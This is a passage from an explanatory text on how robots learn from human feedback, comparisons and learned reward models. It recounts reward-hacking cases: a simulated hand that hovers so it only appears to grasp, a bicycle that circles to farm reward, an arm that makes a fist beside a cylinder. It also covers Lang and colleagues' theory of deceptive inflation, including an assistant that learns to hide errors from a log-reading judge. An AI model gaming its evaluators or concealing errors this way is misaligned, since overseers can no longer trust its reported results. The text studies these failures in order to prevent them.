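In an experiment by Hou and colleagues that they review, teachers who saw no sign of learning gave redundant demonstrations. When the robot learned during the teaching and asked for particular demonstrations, the teachers reported a lower mental workload and the robot learned faster. The robot's requests may have helped more than the visible progress, since teachers could use them to decide what to demonstrate next.

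In the opposite case, a study by Vollmer and colleagues, the robot's gaze made it look as if it was learning, although its internal model did not change. People judge learning by what they can see, so the gaze convinced the teachers, who adapted their demonstrations and timing to a robot that would never improve. Dallas and colleagues found the same wasted effort across the studies of non-learning robots.

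In an earlier experiment by Hou and colleagues, the robot moved to a new position between demonstrations. This gave the impression that it was learning from each one, though it learned only after the session ended. Teachers who saw it move attached more importance to variety, and their demonstrations led to better performance. The misleading cue was useful because it pushed people toward the examples that the robot lacked.

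The reply therefore seems right about robots that show something true and relevant. A glance at the bowl meets this standard if the robot is about to reach for it, and it gives the player of Sophie's Kitchen time to approve or object. A nod after every demonstration meets it only if each demonstration has changed something.

Even with an accurate display, the robot still has to interpret the teacher's feedback, and the display may change what that feedback means. A teacher who can see the robot improving may praise the improvement and then expect more, giving less praise for the same behavior. COACH can use praise that fades in this way, while TAMER would have to keep revising its predictions of the teacher's feedback as the teacher's standards rise.

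## A simulated hand that only appeared to grasp

Training can lead a robot to mislead the people who judge it, even if nobody intended this. The best-known case comes from a joint project by the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was meant to grasp objects. Instead, it learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

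The people who trained this robot compared short clips of its behaviour and chose the better one, whereas the trainers who used TAMER and COACH gave scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) explains that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. The method also suits tasks that people can recognise but cannot demonstrate.

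### From choices to a reward

The method has three steps, which run at the same time:

1. The policy controls the robot, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more of the reward that a reward model predicts.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from these runs, each one to two seconds long, favouring pairs on which several separately trained reward models disagree. A person chooses the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair.
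3. Training adjusts the reward models to predict people's choices.

Let R₁ and R₂ be the total rewards that a reward model gives to the two clips. The predicted chance that the person prefers the first is:

P(clip 1 preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If clip 1 totals 2 and clip 2 totals 1, the predicted probability that the person chooses clip 1 is 0.73. Equal totals give 0.5. Training again uses the logarithmic loss, which in the first case is 0.31 if the person chose clip 1 and 1.31 if they chose clip 2, so a surprising choice changes the reward model more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which keeps the prediction below 95 per cent however far apart the totals are.

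People took three to five seconds per comparison, and simulated robots trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward for the same trick by hand, and the resulting backflip was less elegant.

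### A view without depth

Suppose the camera is one metre in front of the object. A hand that stops five centimetres short of the object hides it about as well as a hand that has closed around it, and looks only about 5 per cent larger. A judge would have to notice that difference in a clip of a second or two.

If judges cannot tell hovering from grasping, they choose between them at random, and the reward model learns to reward both equally. Grasping then earns the robot no extra reward, and hovering is easier to learn because the fingers don't have to do anything. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, points out that people watched from a single angle and that the robot never learned the fine motor skills for handling objects.

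More careful judges would not have solved this. The instructions for the project's other simulated robot tasks told judges to "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", but a judge who obeyed this could still have approved the hovering hand. The "can't tell" button helps only if the judge notices that something is missing. The instructions recommend it when a pendulum has left the screen, which is easy to notice, but a hand in front of an object looks like a grasp, with nothing missing.

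Collecting new comparisons during training corrects some mistakes. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, a policy for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. People who see clips of such rallies can mark them down. But new clips of the hovering hand look as good as the old ones, and once the reward models all rate hovering highly, the program is unlikely to request more comparisons of it.

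The reward model may have received information that the judges lacked. In Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, it received the simulator's observations and the robot's actions, while people watched video. If the hand's training worked the same way, the reward model could have distinguished the two positions, but people's choices trained it to reward both. This reverses the case of the hidden block, where the demonstrators knew more than the robot.

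Christiano and colleagues had anticipated a similar gap. The standard versions of their robot tasks penalise large torques (turning forces at the joints), but the researchers removed this penalty because a person watching a video can't see torques. A robot that learns only from that person's judgements gets little feedback that would teach it to avoid straining its motors.

OpenAI dealt with the hovering hand by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. Hovering and grasping then looked different, so the same judges could prefer the real grasp. The lines would not necessarily help them notice a hand that reaches the right depth and touches the object without gripping it. OpenAI gives no success rates from before or after the change.

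### A worse policy that wins more comparisons

Suppose policy A grasps the object in 70 per cent of its runs and appears to grasp it in 70 per cent. Policy B grasps it in 50 per cent but appears to in 90 per cent. Judges who give one point for each apparent grasp will give A an average of 0.7 and B 0.9.

Comparing runs in pairs doesn't help. B's run looks successful and A's does not in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27 per cent of pairs, and the reverse happens in 0.7 × 0.1 = 7 per cent. The other 66 per cent look equally good, and if the judges split those evenly, B wins 60 per cent of all comparisons. Judges who could tell which runs really succeeded would prefer A by the same margin. More comparisons would only measure B's 60 per cent more precisely.

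### Looking better at the expense of the task

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general theory of this problem. It assumes that the policy has access to everything that matters in its environment, but the judge receives only partial observations. From these, the judge forms a belief, a probability for each course of events that could explain them, and calculates the average return (total reward) under that belief. The judge then chooses between runs by essentially the same formula as before, using these averages in place of the true totals. The learning system has unlimited comparisons, but interprets the choices as if the judge had seen everything.

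Lang and colleagues consider this model of the judge optimistic, since real people are less consistent. Even so, if the same events always produce the same observations, the learning system will favour the policy with the highest apparent return. Let J be a policy's true average return and J_obs its apparent one. Then:

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

E⁺ is the judge's average overestimate per run, counting 0 for runs that aren't overestimated, and E⁻ is the same for underestimates. If all of B's real grasps also look like grasps, B has an E⁺ of 0.4 and an E⁻ of 0, which gives 0.9 = 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.

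A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if its E⁺ and J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's. B meets this definition relative to A. Neither this definition nor the next requires the robot to intend anything.

A policy shows *overjustification* if both its E⁻ and its true return are lower than the reference policy's. Suppose policy C grasps the object in 80 per cent of runs but appears to succeed in only 60 per cent, because the fingers sometimes hide the object. Suppose policy A turns each object toward the camera after grasping it, and drops some as a result. The underestimate is 0.2 for C and 0 for A, but the true return is 0.8 for C and only 0.7 for A. Judges prefer A because they see all its successes, although it has fewer of them. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting explaining past work, leaving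 no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that if the truly best policy has a lower apparent return but a higher true return than the policy that looks best, the policy that looks best must show at least one of these failures compared with the truly best one. Its J_obs is higher and its J is lower, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher, which requires a larger E⁺ or a smaller E⁻. If A, B and C are the only policies, training picks B, which shows both failures compared with C.

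Making the judge more suspicious does not solve the problem by itself. Lang and colleagues give the example of a software assistant whose judge sees only a log of its work. If the judge is too trusting of a log with no error messages, the assistant learns to hide errors. In a second example, a judge who is too suspicious of a log that shows little teaches the assistant to produce long logs that nobody wants. A judge who knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly would give correct scores on average, but would have little need to watch.

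### Working back from what the judge believed

The learning system can do better if it takes the judge's viewpoint into account. Lang and Forré (2025) illustrate this with the simulated hand in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. If the designer knows the judge believed the object was in the hand, the judge's approval is evidence that grasping is good, whatever the hand was actually doing.

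A small example shows when this works. Let a grasp be worth g, a hover h and an idle hand 0. In clips from the side, the judge can see a grasp clearly. In clips from the front, the judge thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a grasp and a 20 per cent chance of a hover. Comparisons with the idle hand then reveal two quantities:

side view: g = 1

front view: 0.8g + 0.2h = 0.8

Together these give h = 0, so the system learns that hovering is worthless even though the judge never identified a hover. With only the front view, the judge's choices would fit g = 1 and h = 0, but they would also fit g = 0 and h = 4, which rewards only hovering. Adding more comparisons from that view could not rule out the second solution.

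Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the ambiguity. They prove that the judge's choices determine the true return, up to an added constant that doesn't affect which policy is best, if and only if there is no ambiguity. This condition is written ker **B** ∩ im **Γ** = {0}, where **B** is the table of the judge's beliefs and **Γ** converts rewards into returns. It means that any change in the rewards that alters the returns also alters at least one of the judge's averages.

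A judge who is certain that every front view shows a grasp reveals nothing about h. Lang and Forré describe an equivalent case in which a person checking code misses a security flaw, so the person's feedback is compatible with a reward for such flaws. Adding one piece of code in which the person does spot a flaw removes the ambiguity, if the designer knows what the person believed about each piece.

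Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred return. But the more thoroughly the judge is fooled, the smaller the errors in the assumed belief must be. If the designer assumes 81 per cent when the judge's real belief is 80, h comes out at −0.05. If the designer assumes 98 per cent when the real belief is 99, h comes out at 0.5, so hovering seems half as good as grasping.

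Lang and colleagues tested the idea in four versions of their software examples, using a simulated judge whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the judge's beliefs found it in three versions. In one of those three, the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain, and they attribute the success to luck. Lang and Forré model beliefs about a few features instead of whole courses of events, which is more realistic, but their work is purely theoretical.

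Even a correct value for h is useful only if the training system can detect when the hand is hovering. A simulator can supply that information, but a physical robot needs a sensor for it.

### Better evidence about the grasp

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to language models that use tools. A second model, the monitor, examines the full record of a run and reports any deception, and a verifier checks the report before the system imposes a penalty. The guarantee holds only if the average penalty exceeds what the policy gains from the judge's errors. B gains 0.4 more per run than A, and 40 per cent of B's runs are fake successes, so the penalty for each fake would have to be more than one point. The verifier's errors must also be small enough that a false report never scores better than a true one.

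In a role-playing test with small language models, this reduced deception 26 per cent more effectively than the best alternative. Li and colleagues did not test robots. A robot's full record contains only what its cameras and sensors register, so if they miss the gap between hand and object, the monitor can't report it.

A second camera at the side would show that gap. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) tested an automated judge that classified 180 recorded attempts at three tasks as successful, partly successful or failed. The judge was right 83.9 per cent of the time with one view and 92.8 per cent with several, which cut the errors from about 29 to 13. The designer still has to decide what to do when views disagree. *RMTL* (2026) averages an automated judge's scores from six cameras, because the scores for a single instant can differ substantially. If a hover looked like a grasp from five of the six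 cameras, the average would still be 0.83 out of 1. Taking the lowest score would catch the hover, but would also reject real grasps that were hidden from one camera. Training can also find positions that look like a grasp from every camera, and *CriticHack* (2026) examines how reliable automated judges remain when a robot trains against them.

Cameras also can't measure how firmly the fingers hold something. *When Does Touch Matter?* (2026) reports that a robot relying on vision often detected a weak grasp only when a lift failed, while one with contact sensors could detect it and adjust its grip beforehand. Contact sensors on a hovering hand would register no contact.

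The robot's own sensors miss other things. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016) describes a robot that checked whether its fingers had closed completely, which would suggest that they held nothing. This check works for large objects but can miss small or thin ones, so the robot also compared pictures of the scene taken before and after it tried to drop the object. The system in *Picking Bins Empty* (2026) reads the width of the closed gripper but cannot detect when it has picked up several entangled parts. Width and force readings also don't identify the object, so a firm grip on the wrong one may count as a success.

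A short clip doesn't show what happens after it ends, even if several cameras record it. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes this problem, in which people mispredict later consequences, from the partial observability that Lang and colleagues study. Judges' assumptions about a robot's abilities also matter. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities changed their preferences. A judge who thinks the robot is skilled may assume that a loose grip will hold.

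Lifting the object replaces that assumption with a test. In *Supersizing Self-supervision* (2015), a robot raised each object by 20 centimetres and used its gripper's force sensor to decide whether the grasp had succeeded. In *Temporal Visuo-Tactile Learning for Dexterous Grasp Stability* (2026), the robot lifted its hand by 10 centimetres, held it there for three seconds and counted the grasp as stable if the object had risen by at least five centimetres. The hovering hand would fail either test because the object would stay on the table.

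The system still has to measure the result. It estimates the object's height from a camera image and a depth image, and when the hand hides the object, it infers success from the positions of the fingers. Its labels agreed with manual checks in 9,234 of 10,000 trials. People made those checks from pictures taken after the lift, so a view that misled both the system and the person would count as agreement. A three-second hold also doesn't show whether the hand could carry the object across a room without dropping it, or whether the grip crushed the object.

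## Rewards for progress, from hand-written to learned

Lifting an object shows whether a grasp worked, but only after the attempt is over. A robot that has never managed a grasp fails every lift test, so it gets no hint about which attempts came close. Carbot had a similar problem when it was rewarded for seeking the light only when it arrived. Designers often add rewards for steps along the way.

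In *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning*, Mataric (1994) used a group of up to four wheeled robots to argue for rewarding progress. The robots had to find pucks and carry them to a home area.

### Three ways to reward a foraging robot

Each robot started with four ready-made behaviours: wandering, spreading out, going home and resting. Fixed reflexes handled grasping, dropping and avoiding obstacles. The robot had to learn which behaviour to use in each of 16 conditions, defined by whether it held a puck, was at home, was near another robot, and had reached the "night" phase of its internal clock. Mataric compared three schemes.

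1. The robot earned a reward only for dropping a puck at home.
2. It earned rewards for grasping a puck, dropping one at home and "waking up" at home, and punishments for dropping a puck or waking up anywhere else.
3. It received everything in the second scheme, plus feedback from two progress estimators, which are functions that score a behaviour while it is still running. With a puck in its gripper, the robot gained points for moving closer to home and lost them for moving away. Near another robot, it gained points for increasing the distance and lost them otherwise. If a behaviour made no progress for some time, the estimator ended it and the robot tried another.

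Each scheme had 20 trials of 15 minutes. Mataric counted how many of the 16 conditions the robot had matched with the right behaviour, according to a policy she had worked out by hand. With the first scheme, the robots learned only the few matches that brought prompt and reliable rewards. The second scheme did better, and the third did best.

*Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (Mataric, 1996) gives several reasons why progress estimators help, one of which is that they reduce the effect of luck. A robot wandering with a puck may enter the home area by chance. Under the first scheme, wandering gets the credit, and the robot needs many more trials to learn that the delivery was luck. A progress estimator also rewards every movement toward home along the way, so one lucky delivery carries less weight.

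The first scheme also used a different learning algorithm (Q-learning) from the other two, so the reward alone does not explain its poor result. Comparing the second and third schemes is fairer because they shared an algorithm. The measure still favours the estimators somewhat, because "go home when carrying a puck" was both part of Mataric's policy and something an estimator rewarded directly. She checked separately that her policy foraged better than the alternatives.

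Intermediate rewards are not always necessary. In *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging*, Balch later trained foraging teams by Q-learning and found that rewarding each robot for its own performance worked about as well as rewarding it for sensible intermediate actions.

### A bicycle that circled

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the half of each lap that brought it closer to the goal and could ride back without being penalised.

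This is the same problem as in the flag example, where a robot could earn more by stepping back and forth beside the flag than by finishing. Mataric's homing estimator penalized movement away from home. Her learner was also less prone to such loops, because it credited each behaviour only with the rewards that arrived while that behaviour was running, and did not add in rewards that might follow.

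Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general remedy in 1999, known as potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher for states closer to success. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives this amount in addition to the task's ordinary reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount, the factor by which each step of delay multiplies a reward. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the robot simply receives the change in potential. A loop through states A, B and C then earns:

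(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + (Φ(A) − Φ(C)) = 0

Over a loop of any length, each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the total is zero whatever potentials the designer chose. The bicycle would have lost as much reward on the way out as it gained on the way back.

With discounting, the factor γ in the formula makes up for the delay. Suppose that the potential is minus the number of steps to the flag, that γ is 0.9, and that the robot is one step away:

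step onto the flag: 0.9 × 0 − (−1) = 1

step back: 0.9 × (−2) − (−1) = −0.8

step forward again: 0.9 × (−1) − (−2) = 1.1

back and forth for ever: (−0.8 + 0.9 × 1.1) / (1 − 0.9²) = 1

Finishing and looping are now worth exactly the same, so even a small ordinary reward for reaching the flag makes finishing the better choice. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding F never changes which policy is best, and that no other form of shaping reward can guarantee this for every environment. A badly chosen potential can still slow learning by pointing the robot the wrong way at first.

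### A fist beside a cylinder

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the ordinary reward, even if that reward is wrong. Erdem Bıyık, then a graduate student at Stanford, wanted a robot arm to grasp a cylinder and hold it in the air. His reward required the hand to be closed, the cylinder to be above a certain height, and the hand and cylinder to be at the same height. In Stanford University's *Stanford Researchers Teach Robots What Humans Want* (2019), he says the arm instead rolled the cylinder to the edge of the table, hit it upward and made a fist beside it in mid-air.

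The arm had met all three conditions, at least for a moment. The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp had succeeded because the judge had a poor view, but Bıyık's mistake was to leave out the requirement that the cylinder be in the hand, and better measurements would not have fixed that. He could have added a fourth condition, such as contact with the fingers, but a designer who writes conditions one at a time has to think of the exceptions before the robot finds them.

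Learning the reward from people avoids the hand-written list, but the learned reward can also have gaps. In an experiment by Bıyık's group, people showed a robot arm how to point at a spot on the ground while avoiding an obstacle and staying low. After half an hour of demonstrations, the arm pointed straight up, which kept it clear of the obstacle but missed the purpose of the task. When the robot also asked people to choose between pairs of movements, about 80 per cent of the people preferred the resulting behaviour to what it had learned from demonstrations alone.

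### A sentence as the goal input

Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a typed instruction and output motor commands. The instruction is a goal input like carbot's +1 or −1, but it can specify far more goals. The network turns the words into lists of numbers and processes them together with the images. Training on text and pictures first links "drawer" to what drawers look like, and training on demonstrations paired with instructions then links "pull the drawer out" to movements.

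That second link depends on the recordings. If every demonstration at a particular table shows the same task, a policy can copy them all without using the instruction. De Haan and colleagues' network similarly relied on the brake light instead of the road.

An instruction is also a distal description. "Fold the shirt" doesn't specify where to hold the cloth or how hard to pull. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that language can leave such physical details open, especially in long tasks. A picture of the finished result or a demonstration supplies more of these details, but it ties the goal to a particular camera angle, scene or robot body.

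The instruction specifies the task, but neither it nor the demonstrations give the policy feedback on how well it is doing, so developers increasingly add a stage of training with reward.

### How π*0.6 learns from its own attempts

Physical Intelligence, the company behind the policy in the hidden-block experiment, introduced such a method in November 2025 with a model it calls π*0.6. The method works as follows:

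1. The policy first learns from demonstrations of many tasks on several kinds of robot.
2. The robot attempts a task on its own. A person marks each run as a success or a failure, and sometimes takes over to correct the robot.
3. A second network, the value function, learns to predict from the camera images and the instruction how many steps remain until success. A failed run counts as if success were very far away.
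4. A program compares the predictions before and after each short stretch of movement, and labels the actions "positive" if they gained enough on what the value function had predicted. The person's corrections always count as positive.
5. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with the label as an extra piece of text in its input.
6. When the robot works, it always receives the label "positive". Steps 2 to 5 can then repeat with the improved policy.

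The comparison in step 4 is an advantage, the quantity that COACH assumes people's feedback expresses. Each step costs one point, so the value V of a situation is minus the predicted number of remaining steps. Suppose that the value function predicts 300 more steps and, 50 steps later, predicts 220:

A = −50 + V(after) − V(before) = −50 − 220 + 300 = 30

The robot is 30 steps ahead of where it should be. If the second prediction had been 270, the advantage would have been −20, even though the robot would have been closer to finishing than before. The last two terms have the form of potential-based shaping without discounting, with V as the potential, so a robot that goes in a circle gains nothing from them and still loses a point per step.

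The label is more like a goal input than a reward, because the policy receives it before acting and it specifies the quality of behaviour wanted. Bad runs are still useful, because the policy learns from them what "negative" behaviour looks like, and the robot never receives the "negative" label once deployed.

Physical Intelligence reports that on its hardest tasks the method more than doubled throughput (successful runs per hour) and roughly halved the failure rate. A robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. These are the company's own measurements. The improvement comes from people's corrections as well as the robot's own experience.

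Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) point out in *TOPReward* that the person who marks the runs remains a bottleneck. Murray (2025) adds in *Scaling Human Supervision for Robot Manipulation* that a verdict of success or failure takes little effort to give but doesn't explain why a run failed. Several systems published since π*0.6 try to replace the human marker with a reward model that evaluates the video.

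### Scoring a video from one to five

These reward models usually start from a vision-language model, a network trained to answer questions about pictures or video. Zhang and colleagues sort them by their inputs and outputs. Some score a single image, while others score a video or compare two moments. A single image is quick to process, but the same view can occur at different stages of a task. A whole video resolves more of this ambiguity but is available only after the attempt ends.

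The model in *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) takes a video of a whole attempt, along with the instruction, and scores the final state from 1 to 5. A 1 means that nothing relevant to the task has changed, a 3 means that the robot has made good progress but missed major requirements, and a 5 means that it has met every requirement. In simulated tests, robots learned considerably faster from a trained model that gave these scores than from one that gave only success or failure.

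A model needs examples of failure to learn this scale, but Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot recordings, contains almost only successes. Lee and colleagues therefore made failures out of successes. One method was to change the instruction paired with a video. A video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot becomes a partial success if the new instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure if it is to clean the pot. They also cut videos short while keeping the original instruction. They added real successes and failures from RoboArena, where people had scored robots' attempts, and ended up with about 45,000 training examples.

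The test set has 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot, and a person checked each example. Lee and colleagues ran 22 models on it and measured each model's average distance from the correct score. An error of 1 means a model was off by one level on average. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Average error, whole test | Average error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
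| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

RoboReward 8B is Qwen3-VL 8B trained further on Lee and colleagues' data, so comparing the two shows the effect of that training. The error fell by 0.227 on the whole test but by only 0.079 on RoboArena. Much of the rest of the test consists of relabelled and shortened videos like those in the training set, which probably explains part of the larger gain. The general-purpose models in the table date from 2025, and their successors might do better.

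Errors also varied widely between robots and scenes, which the averages don't show. GPT-5 had an error of 0.283 on one group of recordings and 1.366 on another. RoboReward 8B, the best model overall, was off by 1.394 levels on a two-armed robot.

### From a better score to a better robot

Lee and colleagues then used three sources of reward to train a real robot arm on two tasks that were not in the reward models' training data. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

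| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| none (the starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| a person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The arm clearly learned from RoboReward, and the more accurate of the two models produced the better policy on both tasks. This agrees with the simulated tests, where accuracy and the trained robot's success had a correlation of 0.83. The difference between RoboReward and the person is less certain. If two policies were equally good, a difference as large as 15 versus 10 successes in 20 trials each would occur by chance about one time in five. The trials also don't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

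Chen and colleagues use a vision-language model without any additional training. TOPReward shows it the video so far, along with a statement that the robot completes the task, and asks whether the statement is true. Instead of reading the answer, the program reads the probability p that the model gives to the word "True", and uses its logarithm as the score:

r = log p("True" | video so far, instruction)

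If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.6 as a drawer opens, the score rises from −3.9 to −0.5. Chen and colleagues suspected that smaller models understand the videos but are bad at writing down numbers, and their results support this. With the same Qwen3-VL 8B model, TOPReward ordered the moments of successful runs with a rank correlation of 0.942, compared with 0.316 for an earlier method that has the model write percentages. Robometer, a reward model trained for the purpose, reached 0.858. TOPReward did worse than the earlier method on Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because that model can be prompted only in a chat format.

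A stopwatch would score a perfect 1 on this measure, which depends only on whether later moments get higher scores. Chen and colleagues therefore also scored finished runs against wrong instructions. They report that TOPReward's scores depend on the instruction and that elapsed time alone doesn't explain them. In tests on a real arm, they used the scores to give more weight to the most productive moments of demonstrations. The resulting policies did better than ordinary cloning, in the best case succeeding in 10 of 10 attempts, compared with 7 for cloning.

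In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use elapsed time to label progress in the training data. They take 11 evenly spaced images from each recording and label them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, assuming that later images show the task closer to done. They use these labels to train three separate models: one estimates progress, one decides whether the task is complete, and one compares two images and picks the one showing more progress.

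Labelling progress by elapsed time needs no human labels, but it counts a pause as progress. Training raised the share of progress estimates within 0.2 of the label from 42 to 51 per cent. The rank correlation of the comparing model rose from 0.257 to 0.296, which corresponds to choosing correctly in roughly 65 per cent of pairs, up from 63. These gains may look modest because some of the errors are faults in the labels, as the robot may have been further along, or less far, than its label indicated.

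All three rewards still improved a policy in simulation, and the progress estimates helped most. Weighting demonstrations by progress also improved results on four real tasks. Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward can improve a policy without measuring progress faithfully, which seems to have happened here. The figures for RoboReward, TOPReward and Large Reward Models can't establish which is best, because one measures errors on a five-point scale, another measures the ordering of moments in successful runs, and the third measures agreement with elapsed time.

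### Mistakes that the robot puts right

If every training video shows steady progress toward success, a model has little chance to learn what a setback looks like. Some developers play recordings backward to create examples of declining progress, but a reversed video of a robot placing a bottle doesn't look like a robot dropping one.

In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (October 2026) released ReSTEP, a dataset that records real mistakes. It contains 3,156 runs of a two-armed robot, about 15.7 hours in total. In one task, the robot turns parcels label-side up and pushes them away. In the other, it picks up medicine bottles, shows their codes to a camera and puts them in a basket. Annotators marked the stages of each run and the exact images in which something went wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object.

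Each stage covers a fixed part of the scale from 0 to 1, and the target for progress rises evenly within it. During a mistake, the target falls as fast as it had been rising, or more slowly if it would otherwise drop below 0. It then rises fast enough to reach the stage's final value on time. Suppose the target has reached 0.40, rising by 0.001 per image, when the robot makes a mistake lasting 50 images. The target falls to 0.35. If the stage ends at 0.50 and 100 images remain, the target then rises by 0.0015 per image.

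The size of the drop therefore depends on how long the mistake lasts, not on how much work it undoes. If a bottle slipped out of the gripper over ten images, the drop would be 0.01, even if the robot had to start the grasp again. Wang and colleagues call the targets a proxy for setbacks and recovery, and provide the original annotations so that others can define progress differently.

Wang and colleagues' model, REMORA, keeps a memory of earlier images, because a parcel can look the same at two stages. It also outputs a probability for each level of progress. If the images fit both 0.2 and 0.8, an average would give 0.5, which matches neither stage. REMORA instead picks the likely level closest to its previous estimate. They report that it was more accurate and consistent on both tasks than SARM, an earlier model that also uses stages.

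The bottle task is a much better test of mistake detection than the parcel task. It has 400 marked mistakes, which last just under two seconds on average. The parcel task has only 18, which cover less than 0.1 per cent of the images with stage labels. Every run in the dataset ends in success, so ReSTEP can test whether a model detects a setback but not whether it can identify a run that will never recover.

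### Whose progress the models measure

A reward model's visual input depends on where the cameras are placed. Some of Lee and colleagues' videos come from cameras on the robot and others from cameras beside it, and model accuracy varied with both the viewpoint and the robot. REMORA uses cameras on the robot's head and both wrists, along with readings of the robot's posture. This setup suits the bottle task unusually well, because the robot has to turn the code toward its head camera, which also supplies images to the reward model.

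RoboReward, TOPReward and the Large Reward Models receive only images and text, and ReSTEP's recordings contain no force or touch readings. So these models can judge contact only by its visible effects, like the grasping robots that relied on vision alone. A robot that wrenches a drawer open could earn the same score of 5 as one that opens it gently. None of the four studies measured how often this happens.

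A reward model may also give a low score to a method that works. Zhang and colleagues point out that many reward models learn what progress looks like from people's demonstrations, but a robot can often complete the same task through a different sequence of actions. Suppose people always centre a parcel and then flip it, and a robot discovers how to do both in one movement. A model that learned the usual order may not recognise when the robot is halfway done. Mataric's measure had a similar bias, since it counted a robot as correct only when it agreed with her own policy.

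The studies don't test this directly. A suitable test would score several successful methods for the same task, including some that no person had demonstrated, and check whether those received lower scores. Until then, the likely effect has to be inferred from how each system uses its scores.

Lee and colleagues' scale should be the most tolerant, because it rates only the final state. If the model applies it correctly, a parcel in the right place earns a 5 however it got there. A model trained only on people's methods might still misjudge the video.

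Scoring the robot during the run is riskier, but the formula from 1999 limits the harm. If the reward is only the change in estimated progress, without discounting, the robot regains whatever it lost during an apparent setback once the model's estimate reflects the result. Wu and colleagues instead use the progress estimate itself as the reward at every step. The policies in their tests still improved, but if finishing ends the run, the robot can collect more reward by delaying, as it can with a trainer's steady praise.

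Chen and colleagues' weighting of demonstrations can't penalize a method the robot invents, since the robot only copies. But it could weaken a useful part of the person's method, because a moment counts for less if the estimated chance of completion falls during it. When an operator has the robot lean over to look for a hidden block, the arm moves away from its work and nothing on the table changes, so the weighting might give less weight to the movement that allowed the robot to choose the correct hand.
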